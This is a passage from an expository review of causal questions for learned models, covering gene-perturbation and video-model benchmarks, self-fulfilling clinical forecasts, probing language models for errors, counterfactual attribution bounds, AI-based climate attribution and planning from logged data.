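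Training on interventions helps, but people usually want forecasts for interventions that nobody has tried, so the model has to generalise from the ones it was trained on. Biologists have studied this problem extensively with genes.

### Switching genes on and off

Researchers can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in a cell, then measure how thousands of other genes respond. They can't test every gene or pair of genes in every type of cell, so they want a model to predict the rest. Several candidates are foundation models, which developers train on measurements from millions of cells, most of them undisturbed, and then adapt to these experiments.

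Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. The first experiment used data from a leukaemia cell line in which either one gene or a pair of genes had been made more active, covering 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The researchers trained the models on all 100 single-gene changes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits and measured the error over the 1,000 most active genes.

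They used an additive baseline for comparison, which adds up the separate effects of the two genes. If a third gene has a log activity of 2.0 normally, 3.0 when gene A is raised and 2.5 when gene B is raised, the baseline predicts 3.5 when both are raised. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

One reason is that the additive baseline is nearly always right. Only 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a responding gene, about 4%, departed detectably from the sum. A more complex model could improve on that baseline in these cases, but none of the deep models found them better than a baseline that predicts no change.

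The second experiment tested how well models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes absent from the training data. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response to the training perturbations. For most genes, three foundation models made nearly the same prediction whichever gene was perturbed. Only a linear model that had learned from perturbations in another experiment, usually on a different cell line, consistently beat all the others. Pretraining on ordinary cell data gave only a small benefit.

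The additive baseline uses the measured effects of real interventions and makes the causal assumption that those effects don't interact, so its results don't show that association is good enough for predicting interventions. A large model of mostly undisturbed cells did poorly at supplying the missing effects. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* makes the related point that success at labelling cell types is not evidence of an ability to predict interventions.

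The first study used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines or other laboratory lines. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets, using 24 measures of success. Its results explain some of the conflicting claims in the field. Predicted and true gene activity usually had a correlation above 0.95, whichever model made the prediction, because most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so a model can score well on this measure by describing the undisturbed cell.

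The rankings changed when the task was to predict which genes respond. PerturbNet, a deep generative model, was clearly the best, with an average overlap of 0.56 between the genes it predicted would change and those that did. For pairs of genes, additive and linear baselines remained very competitive and often performed best if the training data included at least one gene of the pair. No method consistently carried a known effect over to new cell types.

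In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare each prediction with the average response to the training perturbations. For the 100 genes that respond most strongly, they count how often a model gets the direction of change right. On a line of retinal cells, kernel ridge regression, a simple statistical method, beat the average response by 2.31 percentage points (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18). It had no advantage on one set of leukaemia data, and the result on another was inconclusive. They also show that shuffling the predicted values among the genes doesn't change two popular measures of error, so a model could do well on these measures while predicting the right amounts of change for the wrong genes.

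The outlook is less bleak than it was in 2025, but it has not reversed. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open because some newer measures favour foundation models, and it advises choosing measures that suit the intended use.

Predicting the effects of perturbations in new cell types is a transportability problem as well as an intervention problem. Li and colleagues found that predictions could carry over between cells that were very different before a perturbation but responded to it in the same way, and could fail between similar cells that responded differently. Dibaeinia, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Cells Need Context, Not Just Scale*, argue that the models lack data from enough biological contexts and that making them larger will not help. The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, an open competition, tests the hardest version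 of the problem by asking for predictions in cell types for which entrants get no perturbation data.

### Videos that differ in one physical detail

Developers of video generators often describe them as simulators for driving and robotics. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, test whether such a model responds correctly when one detail of its instructions changes. Each of their 319 tests works as follows:

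1. Take a real frame from a driving or robot-arm dataset, just before an action begins.
2. Write two prompts that differ in one physical variable, such as whether a car accelerates gently or as hard as it can. Neither prompt mentions the result.
3. Generate a video from each prompt, starting from the same frame.
4. Ask a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether the actions differ as prompted, whether the motions diverge in a physically plausible way, whether the background stays the same, and whether the final outcomes differ in the right direction.

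The judge agreed with human labels 82.3% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 84.0% of the time. The overall score is the average pass rate on the four questions. The table shows the top three of the nine models and one of the open-source models:

| Model | Physics, each video alone | Physics, compared as a pair | Right difference in outcome | Overall paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
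| Grok Imagine | 70.5% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 69.7% | 40.1% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 74.0% | 28.8% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 64.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 27.0% |

The overall score overstates how well weak models do. A generator that ignored the changed detail and produced the same video twice would presumably pass the question about the background and fail the other three, scoring 25%. The four open-source models averaged 27.8%. The outcome column is more relevant to anyone who wants to forecast the result of an action.

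Cai and colleagues emphasise pairs in which both videos look convincing but don't differ as they should. These failures are dangerous because they can't be detected from either video alone, but they seem to be a small share of all failures. The outcome was wrong in only 8.3% of the 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check. Most failures therefore occur in pairs where at least one video has a fault, such as not showing the prompted action.

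The models did best when the changed detail was easy to see. They produced the right difference in outcome in 40.4% of tests that varied force or speed, but in only 14.2% of those that varied surface friction and 7.4% of a subset about object mass. A light cup and a heavy block can look the same in the first frame, so the model has to work out the consequences from the description.

These scores date from May 2026, and newer generators may do better. The test also uses only one video per prompt, so some pairs may differ by chance. Giving a model the same prompt twice would show how often that happens.

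### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sometimes the forecast itself changes the conditions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with a poor forecast. However, fast-growing tumours, which have the worst forecasts, respond best to radiotherapy.

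Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours. Radiotherapy raises their survival rate from 30% to 50%, while 70% of the others survive with or without it. The hospital used to give everyone radiotherapy, so the model correctly learned survival rates of 50% and 70%.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
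| Treat only those with a good forecast | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The new policy lowers survival by 10 points and raises the AUC, because the patients with poor forecasts now do worse. Someone who monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

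A good policy can have the opposite effect. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody and then used a model to find high-risk patients, giving radiotherapy to those with fast-growing tumours. Survival would rise from 50% to 60%, but the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. Withdrawing the model because its AUC fell would be a mistake.

Another common measure is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, half of the patients given a 50% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then for every group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. Stable calibration therefore shows that using the model had no important effect. In the radiotherapy example, calibration reveals the problem, because only 30% of the patients given a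 50% chance now survive. But in a real hospital, a new drug or a different mix of patients could also cause such a gap.

The proofs cover a simple case where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. But the basic problem doesn't depend on these restrictions. The hospital needed two forecasts for each patient, one with radiotherapy and one without, and the model provided only the first.

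Relying on a single forecast can also prevent a hospital from discovering its mistake. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If that life support later improves, the records will not show that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receive it.

To find out whether using a model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. This measures the effect of introducing the model, including how people respond to its forecasts.

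### Predicting a model's own mistakes

We can also forecast the behaviour of a learned model itself. Someone who deploys a language model, for example, would like to know when its answers will be wrong, especially on unfamiliar inputs. A probe can learn to recognise activations that accompany wrong answers, but the association may not hold in new conditions. Activations that the model uses to reach its answer might predict errors more reliably when conditions change.

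Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether a price lies between two others. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, use distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that carries a key variable, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
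2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy that part of its activations into runs on several familiar prompts.
3. Check whether the outputs change as the proposed algorithm predicts.
4. If they usually do, forecast that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

The researchers then altered the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as replacing dollars with lira. The table gives the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones in five of the ten altered settings. "Confidence" uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer, in whichever version of this measure worked best.

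| Task and change | Confidence | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Naming who receives a gift, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, new language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

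Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings. The ordinary probe had done better on familiar price questions, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.91, so a comparison on familiar data would have favoured the wrong method.

These comparisons vary the method as well as the activations, so a fairer test of whether causal features are more stable is to train the same kind of probe on each set of activations. A probe on the causal variables beat one on the last word of the prompt in all six altered settings of the first three tasks, by 0.02 to 0.22. In the other two tasks, the scores were almost identical, probably because the two probes used nearly the same activations. These scores support the main claim, except that on reworded gift sentences, a probe on activations outside the causal variables did better (0.75) than the probe on the causal variables (0.67).

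Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried the approach on a harder problem in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two language models wrote programs and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each program was correct. The goal was to predict which verdicts were right.

When the programming language changed, an ordinary probe's AUC on Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while the AUC of a probe restricted to six causal directions fell from 0.76 to 0.73. The restricted probe's AUC was on average 0.042 ± 0.021 higher than that of the best non-causal method for each pair of languages. Probes on six random directions scored 0.48 to 0.61, so using fewer directions doesn't explain the gain. For the other model, gpt-oss-20b, the causal methods had no significant advantage.

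The predictors did worse when moved to a different set of programming problems. When the researchers trained the predictors for Qwen3-Coder on competition-style puzzles and tested them on practical tasks, the AUC of every trained predictor fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as guessing. The model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.55.

Activations that control a model's answer may not predict whether that answer is correct. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, swapping the causal directions produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, but a probe on those directions predicted correctness little better than chance when the language changed. In two earlier layers, where swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, the probe predicted correctness somewhat better. This may be because a late layer holds little more than the decision to say "yes", which is the same whether or not the program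 works. Huang and colleagues also found representations with strong causal effects that predicted correctness poorly, and suggest that the model computes these variables easily even when its final answer is wrong.

Any method that reads activations also has to be compared with the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studied cases where probes seemed to reveal knowledge that was missing from a model's answers. Most of the probes' advantage was already visible in how much higher the model scored one answer than the other. A model that answers "no" too often may still give "yes" a higher score when "yes" is correct than when it is wrong. Moving the threshold between the two answers then corrects many of the model's mistakes without access to activations. After such corrections, the probes' remaining advantage was 0.008 to 0.076 in AUC.

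A predictor can also achieve a good AUC by recognising difficult problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder reached an AUC of only 0.62 after a change of language, and the causal methods no longer outperformed the others. Such predictors could help a programmer decide which problems need proper tests, but they are poor at identifying which of several verdicts on the same problem to trust.

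## Attributing a particular outcome to a cause

Unlike forecasting, attribution starts from a known outcome and means determining whether a particular cause was responsible for it. For example, whether treatment caused a patient's recovery depends on what would have happened to the same patient without it. Nobody observed that, so the question is counterfactual. A trial can show that treatment raises the recovery rate across the clinic by 10 percentage points without showing whether it caused this patient's recovery.

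### Infer the noise, change the cause, recompute

Given a structural causal model, Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the noise in this particular case.
2. Action: replace the equation for the cause with the value it might have had.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome, keeping the inferred noise.

Suppose a severely ill patient received the treatment and recovered. In the clinic's equations, a patient recovers if the random number U_R is less than 0.8 + 0.1·T − 0.5·S. This threshold is 0.4 for a treated severe patient, so U_R must have been between 0 and 0.4. Without treatment the threshold would have been 0.3, so the probability that this patient would still have recovered is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. There is therefore a 25% chance that the patient would not have recovered without the treatment.

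Skipping the first step gives a very different answer, 70%, which is the chance that severe patients in general would not recover untreated. This leaves out the patient's own recovery, which is evidence of an unusually low U_R.

The 25% also depends on the form of the equation, which the data do not determine. Suppose that untreated severe patients recover when U_R is at least 0.7 instead of when it is below 0.3. Their chance of recovery is still 30%, so every record and every trial would look the same. But a treated severe patient who recovered has a U_R below 0.4 and could not have recovered untreated, so the 25% becomes 100%.

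### Two models with the same trial results

A smaller example shows how much the answers can differ. Let X be treatment, Y recovery, and U a fair coin flip that nobody can see. In one model, Y = U. In the other, Y = X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1.

| Hidden U | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | Y = X xor U, untreated | Y = X xor U, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
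| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so half of the patients recover under both models, with or without treatment. A trial with a million patients would find no average effect under either model. Yet the treatment affects nobody under Y = U, while under Y = X xor U it affects everybody, curing half of the patients and preventing the other half from recovering. A treated patient who recovered would certainly have recovered without the treatment under the first model, and certainly would not have under the second.

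Treating the same patient on two occasions would help only if U were the same both times. A measurable marker for U would help more, because researchers could then report results separately for the two kinds of patient, and the models would predict different results for each kind. Otherwise, one needs an assumption. Wu and Wang list several, including monotonicity (the treatment never prevents a recovery) and rank preservation (patients who would do better than others without treatment would also do better than them with it).

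### How many recoveries the treatment explains

The probability of necessity is the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without treatment. As Wu and Wang point out, it is a probabilistic version of the legal "but-for" test of whether an outcome would have occurred without the act in question.

The clinic's records and a trial on the same population can put limits on this probability, even if nobody has recorded severity. Suppose the trial has shown that 55% of patients recover when nobody receives treatment. Among the 1,000 patients in the records:

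1. Without any treatment, 550 would recover.
2. The untreated patients who did recover account for 350 of these, so the other 200 must be among the 500 treated patients.
3. Of the treated patients, 250 recovered. At most 200 of them would have recovered anyway, so at least 50 owe their recovery to the treatment. That is 20% of treated recoveries.
4. At the other extreme, all 200 might be among the 250 treated patients who did not recover, because the treatment harmed them. Then every one of the 250 recoveries is due to the treatment.

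The probability of necessity is therefore between 20% and 100%. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the general limits in 2000. The lower one is

[P(R = 1) − P(R = 1 | do(T = 0))] / P(T = 1, R = 1) = (0.60 − 0.55)/0.25 = 0.20,

or zero if that is negative. The upper one is

[P(R = 0 | do(T = 0)) − P(T = 0, R = 0)] / P(T = 1, R = 1) = (0.45 − 0.15)/0.25 = 1.2,

which becomes 1, since no probability can be higher.

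Recording severity narrows the range, because the same counting then works separately for severe and mild patients:

| Treated patients | Recovered | Would have recovered untreated | Fewest recoveries due to treatment | Most recoveries due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (400) | 160 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Mild (100) | 90 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| All (500) | 250 | 200 | 50 | 180 |

The improvement comes from the mild patients. Only 10 of the treated mild patients did not recover, so at least 70 of the 80 who would have recovered anyway were among the 90 who did, and the treatment caused at most 20 of those recoveries. Overall, the treatment caused between 50 and 180 of the 250 recoveries, or 20% to 72%.

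A court asking whether the treatment was more likely than not responsible for a recovery could answer no for a mild patient, because the probability is at most 22%. It could not decide for a severe patient, because the probability could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. If the treatment never prevents a recovery, both probabilities equal their lower limits and the overall probability is exactly 20%. Trial data can refute that assumption, for example by showing harm in some group, but cannot confirm it. The overall probability also depends on whose recoveries are counted. In the trial's treated arm, where half of the patients are severe, its limits would be 15% and 46%.

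Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, describes a hypothetical school programme with an average effect of about zero, where limits of this kind might show that between 12% and 23% of pupils benefited. A trial alone could not give a lower limit of 12%, since a programme that affects nobody also has an average effect of zero. That would require further evidence, such as records showing that pupils who choose for themselves whether to take part do better than those in either arm of the trial. Maringgele says these methods are rarely used partly because of a lack of software and of advice on which one to choose.

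### Rerunning one forward pass

A language model's forward pass turns a prompt into probabilities for the next word. Apart from small rounding differences, it gives the same result every time, so there is no noise to infer. Although no one can observe how the patient would have fared without treatment, an experimenter can rerun the network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see the result in a fraction of a second.

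Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their example, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in". In their view, patching alone cannot answer this question.

This question hardly needs an experiment, because in the paper's notation each layer depends only on the layer before it. Once all of layer 5 has its Colosseum values, the later layers do exactly what they do for the Colosseum prompt, so if the model answers "Rome" to that prompt, it will answer "Rome" here. The result doesn't show where the network stores locations. Replacing only part of the layer is more informative, and it also takes only one rerun.

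Part of the disagreement is about what stays fixed. Chatbots usually pick the next word at random from the computed probabilities. Suppose a patch changes "Paris" from 60% to 40% and "Rome" from 40% to 60%, and that the unpatched model happened to say "Paris". Two samplers that both draw a random number u between 0 and 1 can disagree about the counterfactual:

- One says "Paris" whenever u is below the probability of "Paris". The original answer means that u was below 0.6, and the patched model would have said "Rome" only if u was at least 0.4, a chance of one in three.
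- The other says the more probable word whenever u is below that word's probability. The patched model would then certainly have said "Rome".

Both samplers produce each word with the right frequency, so the patient's problem arises here too. But an engineer can look up which sampler ran and which random number it drew. Developers who want to settle such questions after an incident need to save the sampler's settings and random seed along with the prompt and model version.

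The rest of the disagreement is about generalisation. Joshi and colleagues accept that, "for this specific forward pass", the model would have answered "Rome". They reject the inference that the same holds for other prompts, or that layer 5 encodes location. They are right to be cautious about those broader claims, but "unverifiable" is too strong for the claim about the single pass.

They also mention a question that matters for safety: would this output have been harmful if the developers had not intervened? For one reply, the developers can run the model again without the intervention. For an agent that has been exchanging emails with people, the developers would also need to know how those people would have answered different emails, a counterfactual about the world that they can't settle by rerunning the model.

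### Scores for input features

Feature attribution scores are the most common tools for explaining a single prediction. SHAP, a popular family of these scores, uses an idea from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders. At each step, it has to substitute something for the inputs it has not yet revealed.

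That choice can change the sign of a score. Consider the network trained on the clinic's severity and treatment columns, which forecasts a 0.40 chance of recovery for a severe, treated patient:

| In place of a hidden input | Starting forecast | Score for treatment | Score for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value for a mild, untreated patient | 0.80 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Values drawn from all patients | 0.60 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
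| Values drawn from patients who share the revealed input | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

Every row adds up to 0.40. The negative score is negative because treated patients at the clinic are mostly severe. Revealing treatment first lowers the forecast from 0.60 to 0.50, and revealing it after severity raises the forecast from 0.38 to 0.40. The average of −0.10 and +0.02 is −0.04. But switching the treatment input from 0 to 1 always raises this network's forecast by 0.10. Reading the last row as a causal claim would be wrong about both the network and the clinic.

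Joshi and colleagues call the evidence from attribution methods "associational throughout", because the methods don't intervene on the process that produced the data. That is true for claims about the clinic, but changing an input and rerunning the network is an intervention on the network, and they class it as one in their own table of causal questions. The known failures they list are a stronger objection to these methods. For example, some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter, stay much the same when the network's weights are replaced with random ones.

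Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their results cover methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of the two models' scores. SHAP and integrated gradients, another popular method, have both properties. When the model comes from a flexible class, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a prediction responds to changes in a feature.

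A network with one input shows why completeness is a problem. Suppose it forecasts a 50% chance of recovery at a dose of 0 and 70% at the patient's dose of 5. A complete method must give the dose a score of +0.20. One network with these forecasts might predict 80% at a dose of 6, and another 60%. The score is the same for both, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether a higher dose would raise the forecast, but can find out by running the network at a dose of 6. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the same approach in general, which is to define exactly what you want to know about the model and then test it by evaluating the model directly.

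The theorem is about what can happen within a class of models, so a score may still be a good guide for a particular network, but we cannot tell from the score when it is.

### One heatwave in two climates

Climate scientists face the patient's problem too, because they have only one planet and no untreated group. In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America brought temperatures of up to 49.6°C. This broke Canada's record by 4.6°C, according to *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024). Estimates of the deaths range from hundreds to more than a thousand. Scientists want to know how much of this was due to climate change.

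One approach compares how often such events occur in climates with and without human influence. World Weather Attribution, a group that analyses extreme weather soon after it happens, estimated that heat like this was a once-in-1,000-years event in the climate of 2021 and would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused warming. *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* (Leach, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used a physical forecasting model that could simulate the event in detail, and found that human influence had made it at least 8 times more likely, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 50. *Forecast attribution reveals enhanced heat mortality from climate change* (Shapland, Lo and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to deaths by simulating the heatwave in pre-industrial, present and future climates.

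A ratio of 8 corresponds to a probability of necessity of 1 − 1/8, or about 88%, if warming never prevents a heatwave that would otherwise have occurred. Ratios of 2 and 50 give 50% and 98%. These figures apply to heatwaves of this kind rather than the particular one in June 2021. Without a century of warming, the weather that month would have been different in every detail, so asking what that heatwave would have been like requires deciding what to hold fixed.

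Storyline attribution follows the three counterfactual steps. It keeps the observed circulation (the pattern of winds and pressure that brought the heat), removes the warming from the background temperature, and recomputes the temperatures. It leaves out any effect that warming had on the circulation.

AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather, make the recomputing very cheap. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) used them on the storm behind the 2017 emergency at California's Oroville Dam, in the following way:

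1. Start a forecast from the observed state of the atmosphere before the event.
2. Estimate how much climate change has altered the temperatures, and subtract that from the starting state.
3. Run the same model from the altered state.
4. Attribute the difference between the two forecasts to climate change.

*Using AI-driven weather prediction models for attribution of extreme events* (Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to several heatwaves, including the one in the Pacific Northwest. It found that climate change had made the events more severe overall, with differences between regions. It lists sensitivity to the starting conditions and uncertainty in the estimated warming as limitations. *Forecast-based Attribution of Climate Change Signals in High-Impact Extratropical Cyclones* (Jiménez-Esteve, Barriopedro and García-Herrera, 2026) used an AI model to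 attribute extra rainfall in two storms to climate change. The regional increase was close to what physics predicts, given that warmer air holds more water.

### Checking the learned model against physics

In the most direct comparison for the 2021 event, *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used NeuralGCM and E3SM to examine how hot the same heatwave would be in the climate of 2050. NeuralGCM combines physical equations for large-scale air movement with learned components for other processes, and its training data did not include the event. E3SM is fully physical.

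To keep the observed circulation, they started 1,000 NeuralGCM runs and repeatedly discarded those whose winds and pressure diverged from the observations, which left 86. The observed temperatures about 1.5 kilometres above sea level fell within the range of these runs. They then added the projected warming and repeated the procedure.

NeuralGCM's temperatures for 2050 closely matched those of E3SM when E3SM started with soil from today's climate. When E3SM started with soil that had adjusted to the warmer climate, its temperatures were much higher, well outside NeuralGCM's range. NeuralGCM has no land component and has learned only how air and land interact in the present climate, so in effect it simulates warmer air over unchanged ground. If Duan and colleagues had run E3SM only with soil from today's climate, the agreement would have looked like a success. Physical models differ on how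 strong the effect of soil is, so E3SM may exaggerate it.

Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026), in *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, studied a past event, the European heatwave of 2003. They trained a network on 90 simulations from a physical climate model to generate temperature maps from two inputs, the circulation and the level of global warming. For the counterfactual, they kept the circulation of August 2003 and set the warming to zero.

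By the network's estimate, climate change added about 1.3°C to the heat and made the event 5.7 times more likely, given that circulation. With the circulation unchanged, five-day average temperatures over an area centred on France would rise from 29.3°C in 2003 to 30.3°C in 2028 and 32.1°C in 2053. The 5.7 figure is much less certain than the 1.3°C because it comes from two sets of 100 generated maps, and very few of the pre-industrial maps were hot enough to count. For instance, 17 hot maps in the other set and three in the pre-industrial set would give this ratio.

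The study's strength is that it can check its counterfactuals against known answers, because a physical climate model, unlike the planet, can run the same winds in two climates. On such simulations, the network's typical error was 0.84°C in the actual climate and 0.91°C in the pre-industrial one, so it was almost as accurate without the warming. This shows that the network can reproduce one climate model's counterfactuals, but it will also reproduce any errors in how that model responds to warming. The real circulation of 2003 may also differ from anything in the simulations. A simple statistical method using the same inputs did nearly as well for regional averages, although it could not produce maps.

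### Weather outside the training data

Record heat is by definition rare in the training data, which is a common reason to doubt these results. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* found that AI models' errors for the 2021 event were largest at its peak. Newer models are better. In October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* found that AI models that produce a range of forecasts did better than the main European physical system, even on record-breaking heat. Some of them lost this advantage at the highest temperatures when judged against a reconstruction of past weather, but not when judged against measurements from weather stations.

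So it is no longer reasonable to dismiss AI attribution by arguing that these models cannot forecast records. But skill at forecasting records in today's climate is only indirect evidence of how well a model simulates a pre-industrial version of June 2021. The forecasts can be checked against what happened, while the pre-industrial version never existed.

Other results from the same event give more reason for caution. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) used a model that generates 66 hours of weather at once and can work from the end of the sequence as well as the start. They gave it the atmosphere of 28 June 2021 and had it generate 1,000 possible histories. All 1,000 began warmer than the real weather, by as much as 5.8°C, and stayed warm, whereas the real heat built up rapidly. This is a failure of abduction, because the generated histories start with the heat instead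 of explaining how it developed. Lin and colleagues had not trained the model for this task and did not expect every history to be physically possible.

Duan and colleagues warn that AI models can also drift back towards the climate of their training data. In an attribution study, this would warm the pre-industrial run and so make climate change look less important than it was. Short forecasts leave less time for drift, and Duan and colleagues saw no sign of it in their 2050 runs.

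*Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) examines days on which a wildfire in the historical record grew by more than 10,000 acres. It repeats the attribution with competing models and measures how much the answers vary. If models that predict past fires equally well disagree about how the same fires would have behaved in a cooler climate, that accuracy cannot show which model is right. Agreement would be less conclusive, because models trained on the same records can share the same mistake.

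## Planning with a learned model

A planner uses a model's forecasts to choose actions. Suppose a planner makes the clinic's treatment decisions using the network trained only on the treatment and recovery columns. The network forecasts a 50% chance of recovery with treatment and 70% without, so the planner withholds treatment from everyone. The actual recovery rate is only 55%, whereas 65% would have recovered if the planner had treated everyone.

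The planner's own experience corrects only part of this mistake, the estimate for untreated patients. It soon finds that 55% of them recover, but its only figure for treated patients is still the 50% in the old records, so it keeps withholding treatment. To discover the error, it would have to treat some patients whom the doctors had not selected.

### When logged actions count as interventions

A planner needs to know what happens when it sets an action, but a log shows what happened when somebody else chose one. Kori and Russo name three conditions under which the two agree, given the state that the model sees:

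- Consistency: the action in the log is the same as the one the planner will take. This fails if "treatment" in the records covers two drugs and the planner will order only one of them.
- Positivity: somebody has tried every action in every relevant state. If the clinic's doctors had never treated mild patients, the records could not show how such patients respond, though a network would still output a number.
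- No unmeasured confounding: nothing outside the recorded state influences both the action and the outcome. This fails at the clinic if nobody recorded severity.

With severity on record, all three conditions hold, and the planner treats everybody.

In practice, positivity requires more than trying each action once, because a planner picks the action with the highest forecast, and that forecast tends to be an overestimate. Suppose a log contains 20 treatments that have no effect, each given to 25 patients with a 60% chance of recovery. The planner will choose the treatment with the highest recovery rate, which will typically be about 78% by luck alone.

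Whether there is unmeasured confounding depends on who chose the actions. Data from an agent that chooses actions using only recorded information, perhaps with added randomness, automatically meets the third condition. Logs of human doctors, drivers or traders may not meet it, because people act on things that nobody writes down.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

A model trained on an expert's logs can make a related mistake when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

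In this log, every opened box contains the prize. A sequence model, which predicts each entry from the earlier ones, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always wins. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. Its real chance is one half:

- P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1
- P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

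The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, but the model's own choice is not. Ortega and colleagues show how to correct the calculation. To judge a hypothesis θ about the hidden fact after an action a and an observation o, an onlooker multiplies three probabilities:

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

An agent that chose the action itself must leave out the middle term, because its own choice to open the box gives it no new information. It can learn only from what it finds inside.

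Leaving out that term is correct only if the hidden fact comes before the action. If someone placed the prize after hearing which box the agent had chosen, the choice would be evidence about where the prize is. The problem also disappears when the observations reveal the hidden fact, since the action then adds no evidence about it.

Language models can make the same mistake because they read their own earlier words as input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

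They also describe a second error, in which the hidden fact is the skill of whoever will make the later moves. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half of the time, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, then selects its first card by predicting what a winner would have played. Random players win 1/4 of the time after a diamond and 1/2 of the time after a heart, so the model plays a diamond with probability only 1/3. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always win, because it would continue to play as winners do and choose two more diamonds.

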